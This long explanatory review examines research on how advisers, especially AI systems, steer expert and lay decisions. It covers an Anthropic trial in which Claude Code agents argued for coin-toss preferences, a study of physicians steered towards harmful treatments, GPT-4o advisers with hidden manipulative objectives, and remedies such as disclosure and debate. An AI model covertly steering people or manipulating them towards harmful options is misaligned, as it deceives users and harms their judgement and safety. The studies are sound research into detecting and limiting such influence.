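This assumes that the judge knows how the test works. Suppose instead that she thinks the test is neutral and wrong about one in ten guilty defendants and one in ten innocent ones. When such a test indicates guilt, the probability of guilt is 27 ÷ (27 + 7), or 79 per cent. She would convict the same 60 defendants as before and still be right 70 times, but she would be far too sure of the convictions.

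The prosecutor can exploit this mistake by ordering a less accurate test. Suppose it points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 60 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge then convicts 90 people and decides only 40 of the 100 cases correctly. A judge who knew the test's design would calculate that a defendant it pointed to had a 33 per cent chance (30 ÷ 90) of being guilty, and would acquit everyone. That would be right in 70 cases, so disclosing the design would add 30 correct decisions per 100.

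| Test and what the judge knows | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Perfect test, design known | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best test, design known | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Worse test, design known | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Worse test, wrongly believed neutral | 90 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The judge might detect her mistake by counting the results across many cases, though she could not detect it from any single one. A neutral test of the kind she imagines would indicate guilt in about 34 cases out of 100, but this one does so in 90. Someone auditing a decision-support system can make the same comparison if they know roughly how many positive results to expect.

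### Why silence can give a seller away

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor has to report whatever he finds, but most advisers can keep quiet about an inconvenient fact. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under some conditions advisers gain nothing from this freedom, a result economists call unravelling.

Suppose five vendors sell ranking tools that pick the right patients 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time. Each vendor knows its figure and can prove it at no cost. None of them can lie, but any of them may stay silent. If all five did, a hospital would expect the average, 70 per cent, and pay accordingly. The vendors at 80 and 90 would therefore gain by publishing. The hospital would then expect only 60 per cent from a silent vendor, so the vendor at 70 would publish as well. That would lower the hospital's expectation for the remaining two to 55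 per cent, so the vendor at 60 would also publish. Only the worst vendor would still be silent, and the hospital could infer from its silence that its figure was 50 per cent.

This result is encouraging for advocates of transparency, because nobody has to compel disclosure. Buyers only have to assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, and lies have to be impossible or easy to expose. But the argument fails if any of several conditions is not met. If publishing cost as much as six points of accuracy were worth, the vendor at 60 would stay silent, because it would gain only five points by publishing. A vendor with a bad result could also hide among vendors who had never measured their accuracy, unless the hospital could tell them apart. And if the hospital inferred nothing from silence and assumed that a silent vendor was average, the vendors at 50 and 60 would have no reason to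 publish.

To assume the worst about an omission, buyers also need to know what is missing and which way the seller wants to push them. Every vendor wants to look accurate, so a blank space beside "accuracy" is suspicious. Advice in a conversation has no such blanks, so a physician who reads three true arguments for a drug does not see that an argument against it was left out. She may not know that the adviser favours anything. Even if she suspects that it does, she cannot assume the worst about an omission until she knows which side it favours.

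*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* suggests that knowing the direction of an adviser's bias is also an incomplete defence. It models an AI adviser that is better informed than the person it advises and whose objective combines accuracy with that person's perceived welfare, which gives it an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the person would like to believe. People who anticipate the tilt can filter out the predictable part, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. They resemble the judge who knows the test's design, who avoids being misled but is right 70 times when a perfect test would have made her right 100 times. People who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, and their political preferences then distort their beliefs about facts.

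### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a trial of honest arguments made for an undisclosed aim. Fifty professional analysts used its programming assistant, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reports that each analyst made five decisions, each with two defensible options. They chose how to measure productivity (crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost), how to compare farms, which farms to cover and how to weight them. Finally, they recommended either discontinuing the programme or rolling it out.

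For each analyst and each decision, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour, and the researchers did not tell the analysts. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the agents had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to change position if the evidence contradicted it. Nobody stood to gain from the result, whereas the hospital alert had a concealed sponsor who did, but in both cases the people receiving the advice did not know it was slanted.

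Choices like these can determine the verdict even when every calculation is correct. The cooperative had set a threshold of a 3 to 4 per cent rise in productivity. Suppose the programme raises crop yield per hectare by 5 per cent and operating costs per hectare by 3 per cent. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only 1.9 per cent, so the programme meets the threshold if productivity is measured per hectare but not if it is measured per unit of cost.

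On the four choices of method, the analysts picked the agent's favoured option 86 per cent of the time on average. Without any influence they would have picked it about 50 per cent of the time, because a coin toss had set the agent's preference. To reach 86 per cent, the agents must have determined at least 72 per cent of the choices, since the analysts would have agreed by luck on half of the remaining 28 per cent, or 14 points. Agreement was highest on how to measure productivity, at 92 per cent, and lowest on which farms to cover, at 81 per cent, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

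Some analysts stated a preference before the agent argued for its own. They switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6 per cent when it agreed. The agents therefore changed existing preferences, rather than only supplying a default to people who had no opinion.

A sensible person might well have reacted this way. Suppose an analyst believes that a neutral agent would favour the better of two options 80 per cent of the time. If she has no view of her own, hearing the agent favour yield per hectare should raise her confidence that it is the better measure from 50 to 80 per cent. But if the agent's side was chosen by coin toss, its preference is no evidence of which measure is better, and her confidence should stay at 50 per cent unless the arguments themselves are new to her. If she raises it to 80 per cent anyway, she makes the same mistake as the judge who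 believes the test neutral, even though every argument she has heard may be true. In the trial, the agent's position was slightly more informative than a coin toss, because the agent was supposed to give way to contrary evidence.

### Whose judgement it was

After the task, 77 per cent of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one of their written explanations, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the AI as a source. Someone reading an explanation that didn't mention the AI would see competent reasons and an expert's name, with no way to learn where the reasons came from. The analysts may not have known either. Of those who answered a final questionnaire, 52 per cent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, but Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the analysts who credited it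 with the leading role. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

Mediafax reports that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others, so confidence did not reveal who had followed it. In five other experiments with 3,132 participants, reported in TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro gave deliberately wrong AI suggestions to people answering difficult questions. Everyone could answer "I don't know", but far fewer did so once they had seen a suggestion. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and confidence nearly doubled. Because the suggestions were false, these experiments did not test honest argument, but they are a further reason not to use people's confidence to check whether a system has steered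 them.

TecnoAndroid fairly objects to the alarming reading of the 86 per cent. Both options were defensible, and accepting a convincing, methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up intellectual independence. An analyst with no reason to prefer one measure loses little by taking the agent's. The objection is weaker when many people use the same system. If 50 analysts each choose a measure for their own reasons, their reports will differ, and a reader who compares them can see that the conclusion depends on the choice. If all 50 use agents with the same preference, the reports will agree, and the agreement will look like confirmation. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* quotes the researchers' concern that preferences nobody chose could influence important policy decisions and directions of research.

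### The weaker effect on the recommendation

The agents had much less influence on the analysts' final advice. When an agent favoured rolling out the programme, 54 per cent of the analysts recommended this, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. That 18-point difference is about a quarter of the 72 points for the choices of method, and it could be due to chance. TecnoAndroid gives the statistics for the overall recommendation, which also included the option of prolonging the programme. The p-value, the probability of an effect at least this large if the agents had no influence, was 0.037 without adjustment and 0.069 in the main analysis, which adjusted for some of the participants' characteristics. Both figures come from one-sided tests, which count only effects in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double them.

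The researchers attribute this to the analysts having numerical results by this stage and a threshold to compare them with. This is encouraging because it suggests that a clear standard, fixed beforehand, limits what an adviser can do with arguments alone. But the results depended on choices that the agent had already influenced.

The design may also have weakened the effect. Because each decision had its own coin toss, an agent could favour the measure that made the programme look good and then argue for closing it. A sponsor with a single aim would favour the measure, comparison and set of farms that all supported one verdict. The trial did not test such coordinated steering, which might have moved the final recommendation further.

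In another respect, the trial probably overstated how strongly agents influence analysts at work. The researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences to measure their effect, and Obozrevatel notes that the effect may be weaker in everyday use, depending on the analyst's own views, the clarity of the task and the model. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* adds that the trial covered only one task.

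The agents may also have helped. The 50 analysts who used one took a median of 65 minutes, and three of them made serious methodological errors. The 11 who worked without one took a median of 90 minutes, and six of them made serious errors. Those 11 had chosen to work without an agent and had less experience on average, so the comparison can't show that the agents caused the difference. Still, a hospital or a cooperative that removed the assistant to prevent steering might end up with more mistakes.

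### Physicians whose adviser aimed at harm

An analyst who measures yield per hectare when yield per unit of cost was just as good has done nothing wrong. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a preprint, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could also lead experts to choices that their own profession considers harmful. They had 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care (the intensive treatment of brain injury and disease), make diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases from that field. Without knowing it, each physician used the same model under two conditions. In one, the model steered them towards options that experts agreed were correct, and in the other, towards options that experts agreed were harmful.

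Across 2,485 decision points, the physicians made the harmful choice 2 per cent of the time with the well-intentioned model and 49 per cent of the time with the hostile one. The adjusted difference was 47 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 43 to 51). Correct decisions fell from 83 to 25 per cent. Of the 225 physicians, 190 made at least one harmful decision with the hostile model, compared with 21 for the well-intentioned one. Clinical experience gave no clear protection.

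These figures compare two advisers that push in opposite directions, so they do not measure how the physicians would have decided alone. Part of the fall from 83 per cent occurred because the physicians no longer received helpful advice. The 49 per cent is harder to discount, unless specialists would make nearly half of these harmful choices without any advice. The cases were also an exercise, and on a ward, nurses, colleagues and the patient's progress would give a physician more chances to notice a bad decision.

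Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 noticed something, but only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. A physician who suspects steering has reason to doubt all of the model's advice, including the parts that look sound, but one who thinks it made an isolated mistake may correct that answer and trust the next one.

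The experiment is weaker evidence than Anthropic's about steering people with true arguments. An adviser can argue honestly for either of two defensible methods, but a case for a harmful treatment will usually have to mislead somewhere, if only by leaving out the main danger. In both experiments, experts kept full authority to decide, and most did not detect the aim behind the advice. Barrit and colleagues conclude that expertise and decision-making authority alone cannot make conversational AI safe for clinical use.

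### A hidden aim without special tactics

Ordinary users are no better protected than the analysts and physicians. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisers based on GPT-4o. One was neutral, another had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and the third had the same kind of objective plus a set of established psychological tactics. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in September 2026 under a new title.

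Participants made either three purchasing decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or three emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three inferior ones. The inferior products included one that did not exist and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. Participants rated all the options before and after talking with the adviser for at least ten turns.

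Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, in the published results, the misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five to eight times. The shift was up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional decisions. In the earlier preprint, participants switched to the best option in 31.7 per cent of cases after talking to the neutral adviser about a purchase, but in about 5 per cent with the misaligned advisers. The direction of the effect is clearer than its exact size, because the preprint gives two rates of harmful switching for purchases with the neutral adviser, 35.8 per cent in its abstract and 28.3 per cent in its results. Even the lower rate is substantial for an adviser with no hidden aim, and Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the model may be partly responsible.

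The psychological tactics did not reliably add to the effect. In the preprint, participants switched to a harmful purchase about 60 per cent of the time with either misaligned adviser. The adviser with tactics relied far more on pleasant feelings, diversion and justification than on fabricated information, which it used in only 3.9 per cent of its replies about purchases and 1.9 per cent of those about emotional decisions. A safeguard that checked its statements for falsehoods would have found little.

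The tactics did make more people suspicious. Without being asked, 13.2 per cent of participants in the purchase scenarios mentioned a possible ulterior motive after using the plain misaligned adviser, compared with 28.9 per cent after using the one with tactics and none after using the neutral one. These results need confirmation because each group had fewer than 40 people, so the percentages represent only about five and eleven people. If the pattern holds, users are more likely to notice a sales technique than a bias in which facts the adviser selects, even though the two can do equal damage.

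Most participants called the misaligned advisers helpful. For purchases, 86.8 per cent said this of the plain misaligned adviser and 78.9 per cent of the one with tactics, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral adviser. Nonalgorithmic discusses what a health system learns from a survey showing that its clinicians are satisfied with a model. These figures suggest it would learn very little about whose interests the model serves.

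The study used imaginary purchases and reported preferences, so nobody lost money. The advisers had each participant's personality profile, which a real service would have to infer. GPT-4o is now an old model, and other models may be better or worse at steering. Sabour and colleagues did not follow the participants over time, so it is unclear how long the changes in preference lasted.

### What the participants did not know

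In all three experiments, people could read the adviser's arguments, and the analysts and physicians had the training to assess them, which is much of what the FDA's review condition requires. But the participants did not know the adviser's aim. The analysts did not know that their agent had an assigned preference, the physicians did not know that they were using the model under two conditions, and Sabour's participants learned what their adviser was trying to achieve only when the researchers explained it afterwards.

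None of the experiments included a group that learned of the aim beforehand. They measure how much steering occurs without this disclosure, and are not evidence that disclosure would have stopped it. Sabour and colleagues mention transparency requirements only as one measure that future regulation might include. They point out that advertisers often have to disclose sponsorship and that consumers recognise their commercial motive, whereas people tend to see an AI assistant's recommendation as unbiased.

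In theory, the benefit of disclosure depends on how specific it is. The analyst believes that a neutral agent favours the better option 80 per cent of the time. If she learns that a coin toss made her agent favour yield per hectare, she can disregard its preference and return to 50 per cent confidence. If she instead reads a general notice that half of all agents have an arbitrary preference, her confidence should fall to 65 per cent, the average of 80 and 50. That is too high if her agent's preference is arbitrary and too low if it is not. A general notice therefore makes honest advice less useful to her and still leaves her partly steered. Few people calculate this way, so how they respond to labels and conflict-of-interest statements is a separate question.

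Disclosure of a harmful aim would be easier to act on. A physician who learned that a model was steering her towards dangerous treatments would stop consulting it. But whoever gave the model that aim has no reason to tell her, so she would have to learn of it from an auditor or from a comparison with another system.

Turner thinks users can instruct an assistant to state each choice of method and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This remedy does not require anyone to know the adviser's aim. It would supply the arguments that a one-sided adviser leaves out and let the analyst check whether her conclusion holds under the other choice. Anthropic's trial did not test it. An agent with a hidden preference might also argue the opposing case weakly, so it would be safer to get that case from a person or system with no stake in the first agent's answer.

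## Whether explanations, labels and warnings make people harder to steer

Telling people about an adviser's interests is an obvious remedy for a hidden aim. Researchers tested this on human advisers long before people used language models for advice.

### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of the coins in several jars. The guessers saw each jar briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. The experimenters paid some advisers more when the guesser was accurate and others more when the guesser guessed high. They told some of the guessers whose advisers were paid for high guesses about that incentive.

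Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when this conflict of interest was hidden from the guesser, and about $24 when it was disclosed. Guessers who were told of the conflict discounted the advice more, but by less than the extra $4, so they did worse than guessers who were not told. Such a disclosure helps a client only if it increases her discount by more than it increases the adviser's exaggeration.

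Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons for the extra exaggeration. An adviser who expects the client to discount his advice may inflate it to compensate, and he may also feel entitled to exaggerate because he has warned the client. The second reason may not apply to a language model, but a vendor who knows that physicians ignore half of all sponsored alerts can still compensate by showing twice as many.

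Clients may even follow advice that they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after he disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to comply, because refusing would imply that they thought him corrupt. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. A physician reading a system's advice alone should therefore feel less pressure than a patient sitting opposite a surgeon.

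Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it tended to turn it down, and their clients received better advice. This supports the argument that disclosure deters advisers from taking on conflicts. A rule that makes vendors publish their funding may likewise do more by leading them to refuse some deals than by informing physicians.

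### Labels on messages written by AI

Some disclosures identify the author of a message but not the author's interests. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They labelled the message as the work of an AI expert, as the work of a human expert, or not at all. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far their views moved.

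The readers may not have been careless, since someone with no reason to think an AI more biased than a human expert has no reason to discount its arguments. A label that named a sponsor or an aim would have given them a reason, but the experiment did not test one. An "AI-generated" label on the hospital's screen would probably do little to counter an implant maker's influence.

### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

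People who know nothing about an adviser's motives can still examine its reasons. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether examining reasons protects people when the AI is wrong. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating they read an AI's verdict, which was deceptive about half the time, and could revise their answer. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a short reason for it written by GPT-3, an early language model.

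A deceptive verdict given without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive reason increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Deceptive reasons also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, although Danry and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking gave no clear protection. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

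Participants believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid, but invalid logic made no clear difference for true headlines. An explanation is logically invalid if it could be true while the verdict is still wrong. For example, a city's budget cut last year doesn't prove that it will close its libraries, because it could cut its budget and keep them open. Training people to spot invalid arguments might therefore help against some false claims. It would help much less against the agents in Anthropic's trial, which could argue soundly for a side chosen by coin toss.

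The trivia part of the experiment deserves some caution because one of the paper's printed examples is wrong. It labels the claim that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This mistake does not change the effects above, which come from the headlines.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured how explanations affect people's judgments when an AI is usually right. They asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. Participants judged each image with and without an AI's suggestion, which was right for ten images and wrong for two. Some saw only the suggestion and the AI's confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written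 by a language model.

A correct AI suggestion raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on its own and 13.4 points with a written explanation. A wrong one lowered accuracy by 14.6 points on its own and 21.1 points with an explanation. In one case, the AI misclassified a harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation described textbook signs of cancer, such as two halves that do not match. A layperson could see these features in the photograph.

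Whether written explanations help overall depends on how often the AI is right. They added 4.8 points to the gain from correct advice and 6.5 points to the loss from wrong advice. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate system, the two effects would cancel out where:

4.8 × accuracy = 6.5 × (1 − accuracy)

That gives an accuracy of about 58 per cent. The AI in the experiment was right 83 per cent of the time, so its written explanations helped on balance. This offers a hospital little reassurance if somebody is trying to steer its physicians, because an adviser with a hidden aim can be accurate in most cases and wrong in the few that matter to its sponsor.

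### When people find it worth checking

An explanation can expose an AI's mistake only if the reader uses it to check the answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, though not necessarily consciously. They define overreliance as accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. A person can accept the answer, solve the problem alone, or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting takes almost no effort but leaves the AI's errors in place. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking so much easier that the person checks the answer instead of simply accepting it.

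A simplified example with invented numbers shows when an explanation leads someone to check an AI's answer. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five, and a person would spend up to ten minutes to avoid an error. Removing the risk is then worth up to two minutes of her time. If the problem takes one minute to solve, she will solve it herself with or without an explanation. If it takes three minutes to solve and the explanation takes as long to check, she will accept the answer. But if it takes eight minutes to solve and the explanation takes one minute to check, she will check the explanation, although she would have accepted the answer without one.

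Vasconcelos and colleagues asked 340 people to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Half of the participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which took the most effort to solve. In further experiments, overreliance also fell when explanations were easier to check and when correct answers earned more money.

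This could explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. If a participant has to answer a question about a passage, for example, reading the AI's explanation may take as much effort as reading the passage. Most bad advice also lacks a fault as easy to see as a route that passes through a wall. The physician at the heart failure clinic can quickly check that a patient had two emergency admissions, but she can't learn from that check whether the explanation is faithful or complete.

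Expertise should make an explanation easier to check. Lead author Orson Xu makes this point in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI) about the version of his study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. He says an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, but for a less experienced reader the explanation may become part of the evidence. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) provides some support. Its 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with an AI's predictions alone, although the gain did not depend on their experience.

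Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph, and found that wrong suggestions barely changed their accuracy. Without the AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose, and the result is weak evidence for the resilience that Xu and colleagues see in it. Medical students deferred to the AI more than physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that experience helps. Written explanations did not improve the physicians' accuracy more than bare suggestions did, but they made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.08 without AI to 0.49.

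### Evidence that contradicts the system

Physicians might also discover a system's mistakes by watching what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as having high sensitivity to a treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

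The classification was worthless, because patients in both of its groups had the same chance of recovery. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of treated patients recovered, compared with 20 per cent of untreated ones, so the treatment's effectiveness was 50 on the 0-to-100 scale that the physicians used to rate it at the end. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without treatment, so its effectiveness was 0.

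| Treatment and AI classification | Share of patients treated | Physicians' average rating | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective, high sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective, low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless, high sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless, low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

By following the classification, the physicians helped create evidence that seemed to support it. In the first experiment, they treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so on average about 19 out of 30 in that group recovered, compared with about 14 out of 30 in the other. To see that the classification was wrong, a physician had to compare the groups using only the patients she had treated, who were equally likely to recover in both. In the second experiment, the average physician left about 25 patients untreated, and about 18 of them recovered. This strongly suggested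 that the treatment did nothing, but a physician would notice only if she paid attention to the untreated patients.

The physicians had some excuse for relying on the classification, because they knew nothing else about the disease and their training encourages them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may also have assumed that someone had already validated the AI. Still, their rating of 67.6 for a useless treatment is higher than cautious deference would justify. No group received the same classification from another source, so the experiments do not show that people defer to AI in particular. In an earlier study by the same team, internet users made similar mistakes with a classification that was not described as AI-based.

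A hospital could make this kind of error easier to see by displaying recoveries for treated and untreated patients side by side. *Do as AI say*, a study of physicians' use of decision aids, suggests a calibration phase in which new users work through test cases selected to show the system's strengths and weaknesses. How to design such a phase in practice remains an open question.

### People who stop saying "I don't know"

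A physician who admits that she does not know can ask a colleague, order a test or wait. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the experiments mentioned above, which used deliberately wrong suggestions. The researchers chose six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, because their AI model almost always got them wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for those who could consult it.

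The third experiment tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. The results per 100 questions are below, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

| Condition | Declined | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32 | 28 | 40 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 2 | 11 | 87 |
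| No AI, money at stake | 41 | 27 | 32 |
| AI available, money at stake | 8 | 16 | 76 |

At these rates, a person answering 100 questions for money would lose 50 cents without AI and $6 with it. Participants with money at stake consulted the AI on about 4.5 questions out of six, compared with 5.3 for those without. This fits the cost-benefit account, but participants with money at stake still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. In the fourth experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the share of questions that participants declined fell from 35 to 1 per cent without money at stake and from 39 to 7 per cent with it.

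Having the AI made people more confident, not just more willing to guess. In the second experiment, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when no money was at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that people with AI gave fewer correct answers in total, even though they answered more questions, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

The participants may have had good reason to believe the AI, since someone whose chatbot is usually right could reasonably expect a useful answer. Declining less often might have been an improvement if the advice had been mostly correct, but the experiments did not test this. An article in IBM's magazine Think, based on an interview with Capraro, notes that the experiments also did not test whether uncertainty labels, source links, competing answers or compulsory human review would reduce the misplaced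 confidence.

### Committing first, waiting and hearing the other side

A hospital can change when users see information instead of giving them more of it. In Xu's experiment, half of the participants recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's suggestion. The other half saw the suggestion first and later reconsidered their answer with the suggestion hidden. Final accuracy did not differ between the two groups, for laypeople or for physicians.

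People did seem to defer to the AI more when its suggestion came first. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential laypeople was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the suggestion came first, which could be due to chance. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share was 19.0 points higher. But this measure also counts people who are bad at the task. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5 per cent of the time would have a 78 per cent chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting two cases wrong where the AI was also wrong, and would then count as deferential. Physicians were randomly assigned to the two orders, so this does not by itself explain the difference between them, but the measure is still a poor guide to how many physicians really defer.

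Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before consulting the AI. The evidence that this improves decisions is weak, but written first opinions also show how often the AI changed physicians' minds and in which direction. The analysts in Anthropic's trial could not reliably report this themselves. If an auditor found that physicians at the clinic consistently changed their minds in favour of candidates for an implant, the hospital would have a reason to examine the vendor's funding.

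A system can also try to make users think before they accept its answer, for example by delaying it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such measures. According to a summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the measures reduced reliance on wrong answers but also on correct ones. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a vendor who chose a design by user preference would probably remove these measures.

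Hearing an opposing case has produced a clearer gain in accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people answered questions about a story they could not read in full. They were right 74 per cent of the time when they consulted one adviser who had read the story and who argued for a wrong answer half the time. Accuracy rose to 84 per cent when two advisers argued for opposing answers, and the exchanges were about a third shorter. The advisers in this comparison were people, and one of the two always had the correct answer to defend. The gain could be smaller on a question such as how to measure a farm's productivity, where neither side may be correct.

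Merely listing alternatives seems to help less. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The physicians chose a treatment that experts considered optimal in 56.3 per cent of decisions when AI recommended a single treatment, 47.9 per cent when it gave two or three options to consider, 42.9 per cent when it listed options to avoid, and 47.1 per cent without AI. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically clear.

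The recommendations were poor, and physicians who always followed them would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8 per cent of the time. Many did better by choosing a treatment close to the recommended one, such as a slightly different combination of fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. A few said the advice made them think harder about the patient, while one who received several options found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A list of options gives a physician more to read but, unlike two people arguing with each other, doesn't give her reasons to prefer one.

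All of these procedures take time. If recording a first opinion and reading an opposing case took three minutes per referral, the heart failure clinic would need ten extra hours a month for its 200 referrals. Physicians might also click through the extra steps without thinking, as they do with alarms that sound too often. The clinic could limit the procedure to the 20 patients ranked closest to the cut-off for its 40 places, which would take one hour. But a man ranked far down the list because admissions were missing from his record would never get a second look. Adding ten patients chosen at random from the rest of the list would take another half hour and give the clinic some chance of finding him.

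## How disclosure can help people who game or misuse a system

People who want to exploit a system can read whatever a hospital publishes for its physicians and patients. For example, a referring practice that enters a kidney disease code for borderline patients benefits from knowing that the code adds ten points to a patient's score. Vendors and public bodies often cite this risk as a reason to keep a formula secret. Whether it is a good reason depends on how easily people can game the system and what else the vendor could do to prevent it.

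### From a published rule to a useless measure

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes how people game a rule that an institution publishes for accepting or rejecting them. Each person weighs the effort and money needed to change what the rule measures against the value of being accepted, and makes the change if it is worthwhile. The paper's example is a school that considers how many books applicants have at home, because this number correlates strongly with success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books, which makes the number of books a poor predictor of their child's success.

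Suppose 100 people apply for a loan, and their true scores run from 0 to 99, with one person at each score. Those with 60 points or more will repay, so the lender publishes a pass mark of 60. Faking a point costs 1 and approval is worth 10, so an applicant will fake up to ten points. (Someone who needs exactly ten breaks even; assume she goes ahead.) Everyone from 50 to 59 therefore moves up to 60, and the lender approves 50 people instead of 40. Of the eleven people who now have a recorded score of 60, only one has a true score of 60.

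The lender can respond by raising the pass mark to 70. Nobody with a true score below 60 can fake enough points to reach it, so the lender again approves exactly the 40 people who will repay. But the ten people with true scores from 60 to 69 now have to fake points to get a loan they deserved anyway.

| Published pass mark | People approved | Approved but will not repay | Spent on faking by those who will not repay | Spent on faking by those who will repay |
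|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| 65 | 45 | 5 | 40 | 15 |
| 70 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Applicants spend 55 on faking at each of these pass marks. By raising the mark, the lender shifts this cost from people who will default to people who will repay.

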